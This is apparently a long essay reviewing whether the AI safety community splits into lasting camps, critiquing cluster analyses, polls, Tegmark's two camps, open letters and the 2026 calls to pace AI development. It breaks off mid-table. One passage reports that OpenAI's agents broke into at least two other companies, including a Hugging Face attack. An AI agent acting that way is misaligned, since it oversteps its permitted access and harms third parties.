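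Researchers can also repeat the analysis with different choices, such as how to treat missing answers or how to measure the distance between respondents' answers. *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* did this with data from patients with major depression. The number of groups changed with the choices, and about 60% of the analyses produced at least one group containing 1% of the patients or fewer.

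## Which groups have been reported so far

Researchers and forum users have reported between two and five opinion groups among people who follow AI risk. Most of the divisions are between the AI safety community and people outside it, such as engineers who doubt the danger or researchers who study algorithmic bias. There is much less evidence of divisions within the community.

### GovAI's four clusters

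Schuett and colleagues planned a cluster analysis before they collected answers. They removed respondents with missing demographic data, standardised the remaining data, and ran k-means for every number of groups from two to ten. They used the elbow method and the silhouette score to choose four groups. But they found the four groups "poorly separated" on a two-dimensional map, and they didn't describe what each group's members believed.

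Schuett and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the small sample, poorly scaled variables, and "non-convex" clusters, whose irregular shapes k-means can't follow because it divides people with straight boundaries. A simpler explanation is that the respondents didn't form groups. The study couldn't have detected this, because it never compared its clusters with a single group.

Near-unanimous answers would have made any real groups hard to find. At most seven people disagreed with any statement, and only one disagreed with outside audits. The audit ratings had a standard deviation of 0.525, so standardising puts that person 5.7 units (3/0.525) from the 43 people who strongly agreed. Opponents on an evenly split yes-or-no question would be 2 units apart, so the squared distance is about eight times as large for the lone dissenter on audits. A few people with one or two unusual answers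 can therefore pull the group centres towards themselves, while most people differ mainly in whether they agree "strongly" or "somewhat".

The questionnaire was also long for such a small sample. Five people preferred not to give their gender and three preferred not to give their sector. If Schuett and colleagues treated these answers as missing, they had 43 to 46 people left, or about 11 per cluster, and 50 statements to group them by. With that many statements, even a sharp division is easy to miss. Suppose that two equal factions give opposite answers to three yes-or-no questions about pausing AI, and that everyone's answers to the other 47 questions are unrelated to one another and to faction. After standardising:

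- two members of the same faction have an average squared distance of 47 × 2 = 94, so they are about 9.7 units apart;
- two members of different factions have an average squared distance of 94 + 3 × 4 = 106, so they are about 10.3 units apart.

The silhouette score would be about (10.3 − 9.7)/10.3 = 0.06, even though the factions disagree completely about pausing. The poor separation in GovAI's data is therefore compatible with a real division over a few policies.

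Schuett and colleagues also included each respondent's gender and sector in the data, with a yes-or-no column for each category. With 32 men and 14 women, a man and a woman who gave identical answers to all 50 statements would be about 3.1 units apart. That is a larger gap than opposite answers to an evenly split policy question would create. Since men and women didn't differ significantly in their answers, including gender mostly added variation unrelated to policy. Including sector would have made a cluster of mostly company staff hard to interpret, because nobody could have told whether its members shared opinions or only worked in the same sector. It is better to group people by their answers alone and then look at who is in each group.

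### Field's two worldviews

Field reports that AI experts cluster into two worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. His respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and he uses five of them to define the worldviews. The last three columns give average ratings:

| Worldview | Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
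|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Tool | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Tool | We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Agent | Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
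| Agent | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People with the "tool" beliefs tended to want AGI sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, and asked when we should build it: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 among those who thought we should never build it.

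The "tool" beliefs were also more common among people who knew less about AI safety research. Of the respondents familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents were also asked about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AIs with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The better people knew this term, the less they thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It could also be that people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

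Field's main evidence for the two worldviews is a diagram that joins two beliefs with a line if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). With 111 people, chance would rarely produce a correlation that strong, so most of the lines probably reflect real associations. But 0.25 is a low threshold for treating beliefs as part of one worldview. If two yes-or-no questions each split respondents evenly, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of people accept both beliefs or reject both, while the rest accept only one.

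The diagram also groups beliefs, and Field never sorted the respondents into groups. His percentages show that many of them mixed the two worldviews. 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that those risks were overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views by thinking that the risk is real but smaller than people claim.

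The spread of the ratings doesn't suggest two extreme blocs either. The standard deviations for the five statements in the table range from 1.03 to 1.32. If half the respondents had chosen 1 and the other half 5, the standard deviation would have been 2. A milder division remains possible, because an even split between 2 and 4 would give a standard deviation of 1.

Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements. Such a questionnaire will mainly separate people who are worried about AI from people who aren't, so a single dividing line was likely. But most respondents (57%) agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare we should care about, and their answers on this were nearly unrelated to their other answers.

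Reading a short text about AI barely changed people's opinions, which Field also takes as a sign of robust worldviews. But a text that takes less than five minutes to read would probably change few minds even if opinions varied smoothly rather than forming camps.

His survey is even less informative about divisions within the AI safety community, because the averages for safety researchers probably come from seven people. If so, at least five of them strongly disagreed that we can always turn AIs off, since seven ratings averaging 1.29 add up to nine. They were much closer to academics on whether AIs will be tools without goals. Safety researchers may disagree with academics more about whether people can control AI than about whether it will have its own goals, but seven people are too few to be sure.

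### Two Polis conversations

The 2022 *LessWrong Poll on AGI* surveyed people closer to the AI safety community. Users of the LessWrong forum voted on each other's statements in Polis, and the early results showed two large groups. They disagreed mainly about whether AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2040. The group that thought it was also wanted AI developers to adopt a norm of testing new models in secure "sandboxes", or isolated computer environments. The other group agreed that the chance of an AI takeover was below 15%.

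The statement about 2040 reduces a probability to a yes-or-no answer. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by then at 45% has to answer differently from someone at 55%, who gives the same answer as someone at 99%. This could produce two groups even if most forecasts were close to 50%.

The number of groups also changed as votes came in. One user reported that there had been five groups for a while before they merged back into two. Polis considers between two and five groups, so the number fell from the maximum to the minimum during a single poll. Another user later asked for the results once the poll had settled, but the organiser doesn't appear to have published any. Of the reported statements that distinguished the groups, only the one about sandboxes concerned policy, so we can't tell whether the groups would have disagreed about a pause.

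The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) started its Polis conversation after the 2023 pause letter and promised to publish a report and the data when it closed. No results on the conversation's groups appear to be available. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), a review of its first nine months of work on public input into AI, includes none, but it reports that CIP's consultations produced only a few divisive statements for every few hundred that people agreed on.

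Moderation may explain part of that agreement. In a consultation with OpenAI, the organisers rephrased or deleted statements they couldn't act on, such as the claim that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. That is understandable when the aim is to advise an AI company, but in a poll of the AI safety community, the same rule could remove the most restrictive policies, which are among those that members disagree about most.

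### Five worldviews on Twitter

A more recent project used a language model to sort about 740 Twitter accounts by their owners' views on AI. The analyst did this in several steps:

1. He picked about 50 accounts that he considered focused on high-quality discussion of AI.
2. He used data on who follows whom to find other influential accounts, and had a language model check that they posted about AI. He left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers.
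3. He collected up to 1,000 tweets from each account, about 400,000 in total.
4. A language model summarised each person's views, and he grouped the accounts by these summaries.

This produced five groups:

- the "pragmatic safety establishment", who think that good institutions and technical safeguards can make AGI safe;
- "high P(doom)ers", who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium;
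- "frontier capability maximizers", who want to reach AGI by building ever larger systems and solve safety problems along the way;
- "open source democratizers", who want companies to release their models openly, and governments to regulate how people use AI instead of the technology itself;
- "paradigm skeptics", who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and care more about the harm AI does today.

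The last three groups consist largely of people outside the AI safety community. The first two resemble the two "scenes" that aog described, one around Anthropic and Constellation and the other around MIRI and Pause AI. The language model may have learned about these factions from the same online arguments as aog, so the resemblance isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

Ngo also named five groups in his comments on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, but his are different. He separates the people around MIRI from those around Pause AI, while the Twitter analysis would probably classify most of both as "high P(doom)ers". All of Ngo's groups claim to care about existential risk, so his list describes the community's internal divisions in more detail, but it is based on one person's impressions.

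The Twitter method assumes that people's tweets represent what they think, but company employees may avoid criticising their employers, and many people post most about whatever they are currently arguing over. It also assumes that the language model interprets the tweets correctly. In a companion analysis of posts on Bluesky and Truth Social, a language model sometimes interpreted a post as the opposite of what its writer meant, for instance because the writer was joking.

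The summaries could also create some of the groups. A language model that reduces several hundred tweets to a short description may use familiar labels such as "doomer" and leave out opinions that don't fit them. People who share a label would then look more alike than they are. The analyst could check for random errors by splitting each person's tweets into two random halves, summarising each half separately, and seeing whether both fall in the same group. This wouldn't catch a bias that affects both halves, so he would also need to ask some of the account owners what they think. He doesn't report a test of how well the groups separate.

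The same project used a language model to identify five major disagreements in about 20 essays and reports on the future of AI:

- whether progress will be fast or slow;
- whether the main danger is a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of human influence;
- whether the economy will experience abundance or collapse;
- whether control of AI should be centralised under US leadership or decentralised;
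- whether people can solve the alignment problem.

Five disagreements with two sides each allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of views. A handful of groups can describe people's views well only if a person's position on one question usually predicts their positions on the others, and the project didn't measure whether it does.

### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

The best-known division in this field is between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. Most ethics researchers don't belong to the AI safety community, so this division mainly separates the community from outsiders.

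*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) says the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety became more visible after the 2023 pause letter, which many people working on AI policy criticised. According to the stereotypes, people in ethics care mainly about social harms and think AI is overhyped, while people in safety care mainly about extinction and see AI risk as a technical problem. People in ethics complain that safety researchers take attention and funding from harm that is already happening, and that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. People in safety complain that ethics researchers mock the idea of uncontrollable AI instead of arguing against it.

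According to the essay, the main real disagreement is arguably over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally think someone will eventually be able to build AI that people can't control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. People's views on this affect how urgent they find the problem and which regulations they consider proportionate. But both sides worry about competitive pressure and want companies to be more accountable. The essay also lists other questions that divide people, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether it will accelerate its own development. Many people combine answers in ways that don't fit either stereotype.

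People can disagree on many questions and still form two groups, because those who agree on one question might also agree on the rest. Whether they form two groups depends on how common mixed positions are. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a later version of the argument, recommends testing contested claims empirically where possible. It also encourages people to speak up when they agree with the "other side", since those who think they are alone in their mixed views may keep quiet. If they do keep quiet, public arguments will make the two sides look further apart than an anonymous poll would.

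*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure the split, covering 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by whether it contained safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, and then labelled its authors in the same way. In the co-authorship network, 83.1% of links joined two people from the same field. They shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random 1,000 times and found that chance could not plausibly explain so much separation.

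However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects, and the 83.1% seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. Out of 1,000 links that involve a safety researcher, 735 therefore stay within safety. If the other 265 all lead to ethics researchers, they are the 31.8% of ethics researchers' links that leave their field, so ethics researchers have 568 links among themselves. That makes 1,303 of 1,568 links within a field, which matches the reported 83.1% without counting any links to mixed authors.

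Roytburg and Miller count only safety–safety and ethics–ethics links as links within a field, so any links to mixed authors would have lowered the 83.1% figure. They either excluded mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. The 51% figure has a problem too, because someone with nine safety papers and one ethics paper counts as mixed. The two fields are probably less separate than 83.1% suggests, but more separate than they would be if half the researchers really divided their time between both subjects.

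Co-authorship also doesn't measure opinion. Battery researchers mostly write papers with other battery researchers, but that doesn't make them a political faction. To show that safety and ethics researchers are unusually isolated from each other, Roytburg and Miller would have to compare them with other pairs of neighbouring fields.

The research topics of AI ethics and AI safety overlap more than their collaborations do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them collected from the websites of AI labs and research groups. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and existing harm, and safety papers on anticipating the dangers of more capable AI. Both discussed transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned papers to the two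 groups by where they found them, so they assumed the division they describe. They hope that joint work on shared problems will also bring the communities together.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found four clusters of terms that tend to appear together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers. One cluster is about trust and accountability, and another is about cybersecurity. One researcher can easily use terms from all four, so the clusters don't correspond to four groups of people.

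### Newer surveys and typologies

Some recent studies group people or texts without a clustering algorithm. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses one influential text from each of three groups chosen in advance: people concerned about existential risk, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars. This can show how the arguments differ, but a single text can't represent the range of views within a group, and the method can't reveal a fourth group.

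In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), 93 AI safety and ethics researchers instead described their own main area as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative. These categories are more detailed than "safety" and "ethics", and nobody has to guess a respondent's area from keywords or an employer. Researchers in the same area don't necessarily agree on policy, but a poll could use these categories to check whether, for example, governance researchers support a pause more than technical researchers do.

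For comparison, surveys of the public are large enough for latent class analysis. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 people into four classes:

- "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%);
- "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%);
- "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%);
- "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%).

The confidence intervals for these shares are only two to three percentage points wide. They show how precisely the researchers estimated the sizes of four classes, but not whether the public really consists of four classes. The two largest classes differ mostly in degree. In the "Extreme Alarm" class, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 54% of the "Concerned Pragmatists", and support for more regulation was nearly equal (67% and 65%). Classes like these can arise even when people's general concern about AI varies smoothly.

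### The attempts side by side

In this table, a test of separation means any check on how distinct the groups are, even a weak one.

| Source | People or material | Method | Groups | Was separation tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 specialists, minus those with missing demographic data | k-means on answers, gender and sector | 4 | Yes, with the elbow method and silhouette score; poor separation |
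| Field | 111 AI experts | Correlations between beliefs | 2 worldviews | No |
| *LessWrong Poll on AGI* | LessWrong users; number not reported | Polis | 5, later 2 | Only by Polis's automatic choice of the number of groups |
| CIP | Anyone who joined the conversation | Polis | No results found | No results found |
| Twitter analysis | About 740 accounts | Grouping of summaries by a language model | 5 | No test reported |
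| Roytburg and Miller | 4,564 authors with at least two papers | Keywords and co-authorship | 2, plus mixed authors | Yes, but for collaboration, not opinions |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,550 papers | Sorting by conference or research group | 2, set in advance | No, but they compared the topics |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Peer-reviewed safety papers | Terms that appear together | 4 clusters of terms | No test reported |
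| *The Stories We Govern By* | 3 texts | Close reading | 3, set in advance | No |
| *Studying People to Study AI* | 93 safety and ethics researchers | Respondents chose their own area | 4 areas, set in advance | No test reported |
| *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* | 5,255 members of the public | Latent class analysis | 4 | Partly, by comparing how well different numbers of classes fit |

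## Whether the groups are lasting camps

The groups reported so far come from single polls, tweets, papers or one person's impressions, and any of them could be a passing resemblance. To call a group a camp, we need evidence that:

- a member's answer on one issue predicts their answers on others;
- members keep their views from year to year;
- members think of themselves as a side;
- members act alike, for instance by signing the same letters or campaigning for the same laws.

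A group can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, two researchers may agree on every policy without ever having met, and members of a campaign group may agree on little besides the campaign.

GovAI, AE Studio and the Summit's organisers each polled their respondents once, so their figures are mainly useful for the first test. We have to look to research on American politics for an idea of what the first two tests involve.

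### Consistent and stable opinions

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, described two kinds of "constraint" that hold political opinions together. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Dynamic constraint is the chance that someone who changes their mind on one issue will feel compelled to change it on another.

Converse measured static constraint among candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and in a national sample of voters from the same year. He used gamma, a statistic that compares pairs of people who differ on both of two issues. If a share *q* of those pairs differ in the same direction on both, gamma is 2*q* − 1. A gamma of 0 means that one answer is no help in predicting the other. These are his averages, ignoring plus and minus signs:

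| Opinions compared | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

When two candidates differed on two domestic issues, they differed in the same direction on both about 77% of the time, compared with about 62% for two voters. Converse expected any group interested in politics to differ from the general public in the same way.

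Like the candidates, members of the AI safety community think about their subject constantly, so we should expect correlations like those behind Field's two worldviews whether or not the community has camps.

Voters' opinions were also unstable. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side when interviewed again roughly two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse explained this by supposing that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. If a share *c* have a fixed opinion, the share who give the same answer twice is *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *c* = 30%.

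He checked this explanation using three rounds of interviews. If people had been gradually changing their views, their second-round answers should have predicted their third-round answers better than their first-round answers did. The two rounds predicted the third equally well, which is what we would expect from stable opinions mixed with random answers. The explanation fitted the question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well, probably because a few people had really changed their minds.

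Converse had no repeated interviews with politicians, so he used their voting records to estimate that about 18 in 20 congressmen would take the same position two years later. By the same formula, this means that 80% had a fixed opinion.

Asking people the same questions again can make their answers more consistent. Converse describes an experiment in which students answered a long questionnaire with logically related statements scattered through it. When they answered it again a week later, they contradicted themselves less, though nobody had pointed out the connections.

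The third test needs separate evidence, because people's loyalty to a group may not match their opinions. Voters' party loyalties were far more stable than their views on policy. But among the most politically sophisticated voters, independents outnumbered strong partisans. Similarly, a member of PauseAI might remain loyal to the group while its demands change, and a researcher with consistent views might refuse to join any side.

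Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested whether a change of mind on one issue spreads to others. They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or one of four newspaper opinion pieces, each making a libertarian argument about one subject: rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare or bank regulation. Everyone then answered questions on all four subjects. In a sample of 2,181 congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people who work in finance, answers on different subjects had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.00 in two samples of the public.

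The articles moved the professionals' opinions on the subject they had read about by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and their opinions on the other three subjects by 0.01. The second estimate is imprecise enough that the spillover could have been as large as a quarter of the direct effect, but the two larger samples of the public also showed practically no spillover.

People can hold a consistent set of opinions without deriving them from a common principle. Coppock and Green suggest that people in politics may be consistent partly because others scold them when they aren't. If the AI safety community is similar, disapproval from colleagues could produce correlations that a pollster might mistake for a shared theory of the problem. A member who learns that inspectors could verify a pause might then come to support one without changing their view of open-source models.

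### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that people who identify as members of the community had increasingly split into two camps.

Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think someone will build superintelligence no matter what they do, because of market competition, weak regulation or China, so it is better for their own company or country to get there first. A reader described the position more sympathetically, saying that this group concentrates on making superintelligence safe because stopping the race seems nearly impossible.

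Camp B opposes any race to superintelligence. Its members expect that people won't be able to control superintelligence, or that it will lead to tyranny, the loss of human power or extinction. One supporter argued that the race can only end with the winner, or the winner's AI, gaining total power over humanity.

The fullest defence of Camp A came from a reader who leaned towards it and thought that people who call for a worldwide ban ignore political reality. In this reader's view, they want a broader treaty than any that exists, while Russia is at war in Europe and China is threatening an American ally, and they leave others to work out the details. The reader would have taken them more seriously if they had proposed something as practical as New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The reader also doubted that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence,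 because researchers can learn from systems that fall just short of it.

Tegmark says that Camp A also tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them as safe. In Converse's terms, this is a claim about static constraint.

Tegmark names Amodei as a Camp A signer of an earlier statement, but Amodei's later proposals for binding rules don't fit the tendency Tegmark describes. One person can't refute a tendency, but Tegmark bases his claim on his own experience and gives no count of how many people in each camp support which policies.

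### Replies to Tegmark

Raemon, a LessWrong user, thought the distinction was roughly real and that people should keep track of it, but worried that naming two groups would help create them. The post's title made this worse by asking readers to pick a side. Naming the groups could do this through the scolding that Coppock and Green suggested, because someone who mixes the two sides' views is easier to criticise for inconsistency once everybody knows what each side believes.

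Naming the camps also makes the third test harder to apply. Several readers placed themselves in Camp A or Camp B in the comments, but they were using labels Tegmark had just introduced.

Raemon also objected that Tegmark's two camps don't distinguish "never build superintelligence" from "don't build it until it can be done safely." Other readers replied that the difference hardly matters yet, because both views require people to stop the race first, and a later generation can lift a ban. They mentioned PauseAI and Stop AI, campaign groups that disagree about what should follow a moratorium but are allies until there is one.

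One reader saw a possible exception in people who hope for safe superintelligence one day, who might refuse to support measures that would make it much less likely ever to exist. This difference already shows up in the 2025 LessWrong poll, where a global pause was the most popular policy but "never build AGI" met strong opposition. Camp B would have looked united or divided depending on which of the two policies a pollster asked about.

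Some people back both strategies. One reader proposed a third group, who are deeply uncertain both whether superintelligence can be aligned during a race and whether the race can be stopped, and who want both efforts to have enough resources. Another reader called this group "fake". In this reader's experience, people who claim to belong to it support racing, and almost nobody holds the view sincerely enough to deserve funding for it. Someone else doubted that even most of the group were insincere.

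The reader who proposed the third group and the critic disagreed partly about what a camp is. The reader grouped people by their positions, while the critic grouped them by whom they work for, whom they fund and which parties they go to, and gave little weight to what they claim to believe. A poll records positions, so it could easily find the third group, but testing the critic's accusation would require knowing how the group's members spend their time and money.

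Readers who sided with Tegmark thought the greater harm came from hiding the split. Tegmark complained that most decision-makers recognise only two positions, for AI and against it. One supporter called the AI safety community a "conflationary alliance" between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who don't. This supporter didn't think Camp A's members were immoral for their view, but believed their plan would kill everyone and that it was necessary to tell them so, even if doing so somewhat compromised the forum's usual standards of discussion.

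Both sides of this argument may be right, since a label can describe a real division and also deepen it. A two-sided label would do the most damage if many people hold mixed views, because it misdescribes them, but nobody in the discussion had counted how many people do.

### Open letters as a substitute for a panel

A panel, which asks the same people the same questions on two or more dates, would give the most direct evidence of whether views last. Open letters are a rough substitute because they carry names and dates. Converse made similar use of votes in Congress, but unlike those votes, open letters record only supporters.

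Three letters are particularly relevant:

| Letter | What the signers supported | Signers from leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), among others |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No US chief executive, according to Tegmark |
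| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | An international effort to develop the means to slow AI down | More than 1,300 employees |

Tegmark says that he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US companies to sign the 2025 statement, and that none of them did. This is one of the few cases in which we know that people who didn't sign had the chance to.

The 2023 statement was about the risk of extinction, and the 2025 statement was about a ban. An executive who thought in both years that extinction was a serious risk and that a ban was a bad idea would have signed only the first. Comparing the signatures therefore can't show whether executives' opinions changed or whether the community split between 2023 and 2025.

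The signers of the 2026 letter asked only for the option of slowing down, which is less than the letter's name suggests. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Members of either of Tegmark's camps could sign this, Camp A as a precaution and Camp B as a first step.

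OpenAI itself endorsed the effort in similarly conditional terms. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which the company expected that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it.

Agreement about pacing didn't extend to every other issue. Anthropic did not sign an earlier letter about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run (Willison, 2026). It published its own position three days after that letter. In it, Amodei warned of misuse and of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than those of the United States, but denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

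### What a missing signature can mean

A count of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. To use two invented totals, if the companies behind the July letter had 10,000 eligible employees between them, 13% signed, and if they had 20,000, fewer than 7% did. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or agreed with it but avoided signing things in general.

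Vague wording is as much a problem in a letter as in a poll. Tegmark deliberately left the terms of the 2025 statement vague because he wanted to build political will for a ban first and let experts and legislators write the definitions later.

An OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post disagreed with this approach, arguing that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what it means to develop it as distinct from AI in general. The employee also expected a prohibition to push companies and nations into developing AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. A supporter of the statement answered that it doesn't mention laws, and that biologists observed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1975 without any law to enforce it.

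Another reader signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one, and would happily have signed the 2025 statement if it had contained only its first condition. The reader objected to the condition about public support, because the public had also opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. In a comparison of the two lists of signatories, this reader would appear to have changed sides.

Some employees may also be afraid to sign. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company told him they would have signed if not for the effect on their career. Tegmark offered to collect conditional signatures, which are promises to sign if some number of colleagues, perhaps five or ten, also sign.

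The OpenAI employee thought this fear was unfounded, and wrote that colleagues who agreed with the statement should sign it and would suffer no professional harm. OpenAI staff had signed a petition supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and as far as the employee knew, none had met pushback. This evidence is useful, but it concerns people who were willing to sign, and they were probably less exposed or less worried than those who stayed silent. Another reader guessed that employees were thinking about how their company might treat them in future, which a colleague can't guarantee.

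In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) claim that many people who join AI companies to make AI safer would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race, and urge them to say so publicly. The claim may be true, but it is weak evidence of how common this preference is, because both writers favour a ban and are summarising opinions expressed in private.

A year later, several company researchers did speak up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, responded that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying" but thought no single company or country could solve the problem.

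Hubinger's estimate and Wolfe's remark don't amount to support for a ban, and both men commented as employees of companies that build advanced AI. Coxon had similar fears and left. So neither a high estimate of the risk nor a person's employer is a good guide to what that person will do about it.

### The calls for a slower pace in September 2026

In September 2026, two of the executives who hadn't signed Tegmark's statement called for slower development. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

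One interpretation is that the leaders of Camp A had moved towards Camp B. Amodei wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced of the need for a slower pace. Altman had been more tentative in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", after OpenAI's agents had broken into at least two other companies. He called the break-ins the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally".

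Alternatively, both men may always have been willing to slow down under certain conditions, and those conditions had now arrived. Suppose each person supports slowing AI once the danger they perceive, *D*, reaches their own threshold, *T*. In an invented example, if 100 people have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100 and events raise everyone's *D* from 30 to 60, support doubles from 30% to 60% without anyone's threshold changing. A fall in thresholds could produce the same rise, so a pollster who asks only whether people support a slower pace can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in circumstances.

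Amodei gives reasons that fit the second interpretation. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal. He also names two new dangers, AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents.

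This account's weakness is that Amodei described his condition after it had been met. Anthropic's old pledge to pause stated a condition in advance, but the company dropped the pledge only seven months before the essay, so its threshold for stopping evidently wasn't fixed. OpenAI's conditional statement in July came before Altman's stronger one in September, but after the attack.

Commercial motives are also possible. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people saw Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, though he chose to take its arguments at face value.

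On balance, a conditional preference explains Amodei's position better than a change of camp does. Someone who had joined Camp B would have stopped competing to build superintelligence. Amodei wanted a coordinated slowdown in which companies lost no commercial advantage and the United States kept its lead, and in November he was still rejecting a pause. Altman's few short remarks are not enough to decide between the two interpretations.

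Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause, so if he said yes, his dispute with Camp B would be about what is feasible. If he said no, because of AI's benefits or his confidence that Anthropic can build it safely, the dispute would be about the goal. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would say no.

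The executives who endorsed pacing didn't all mean the same thing by it. Amodei wanted AI's capabilities to improve more slowly. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, a company could keep using increasingly capable models internally to build their successors, which is the process that worries Amodei most.

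The two companies did act alike in some ways. Altman matched Amodei's commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and both companies delayed training runs that autumn. But companies that don't belong to the same lasting camp may still act alike because they face the same incidents, regulators and public pressure.

### Whether argument changes minds

If views in a camp are stable, they should survive serious engagement with the other side's arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the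 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two were experts.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Median hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 |
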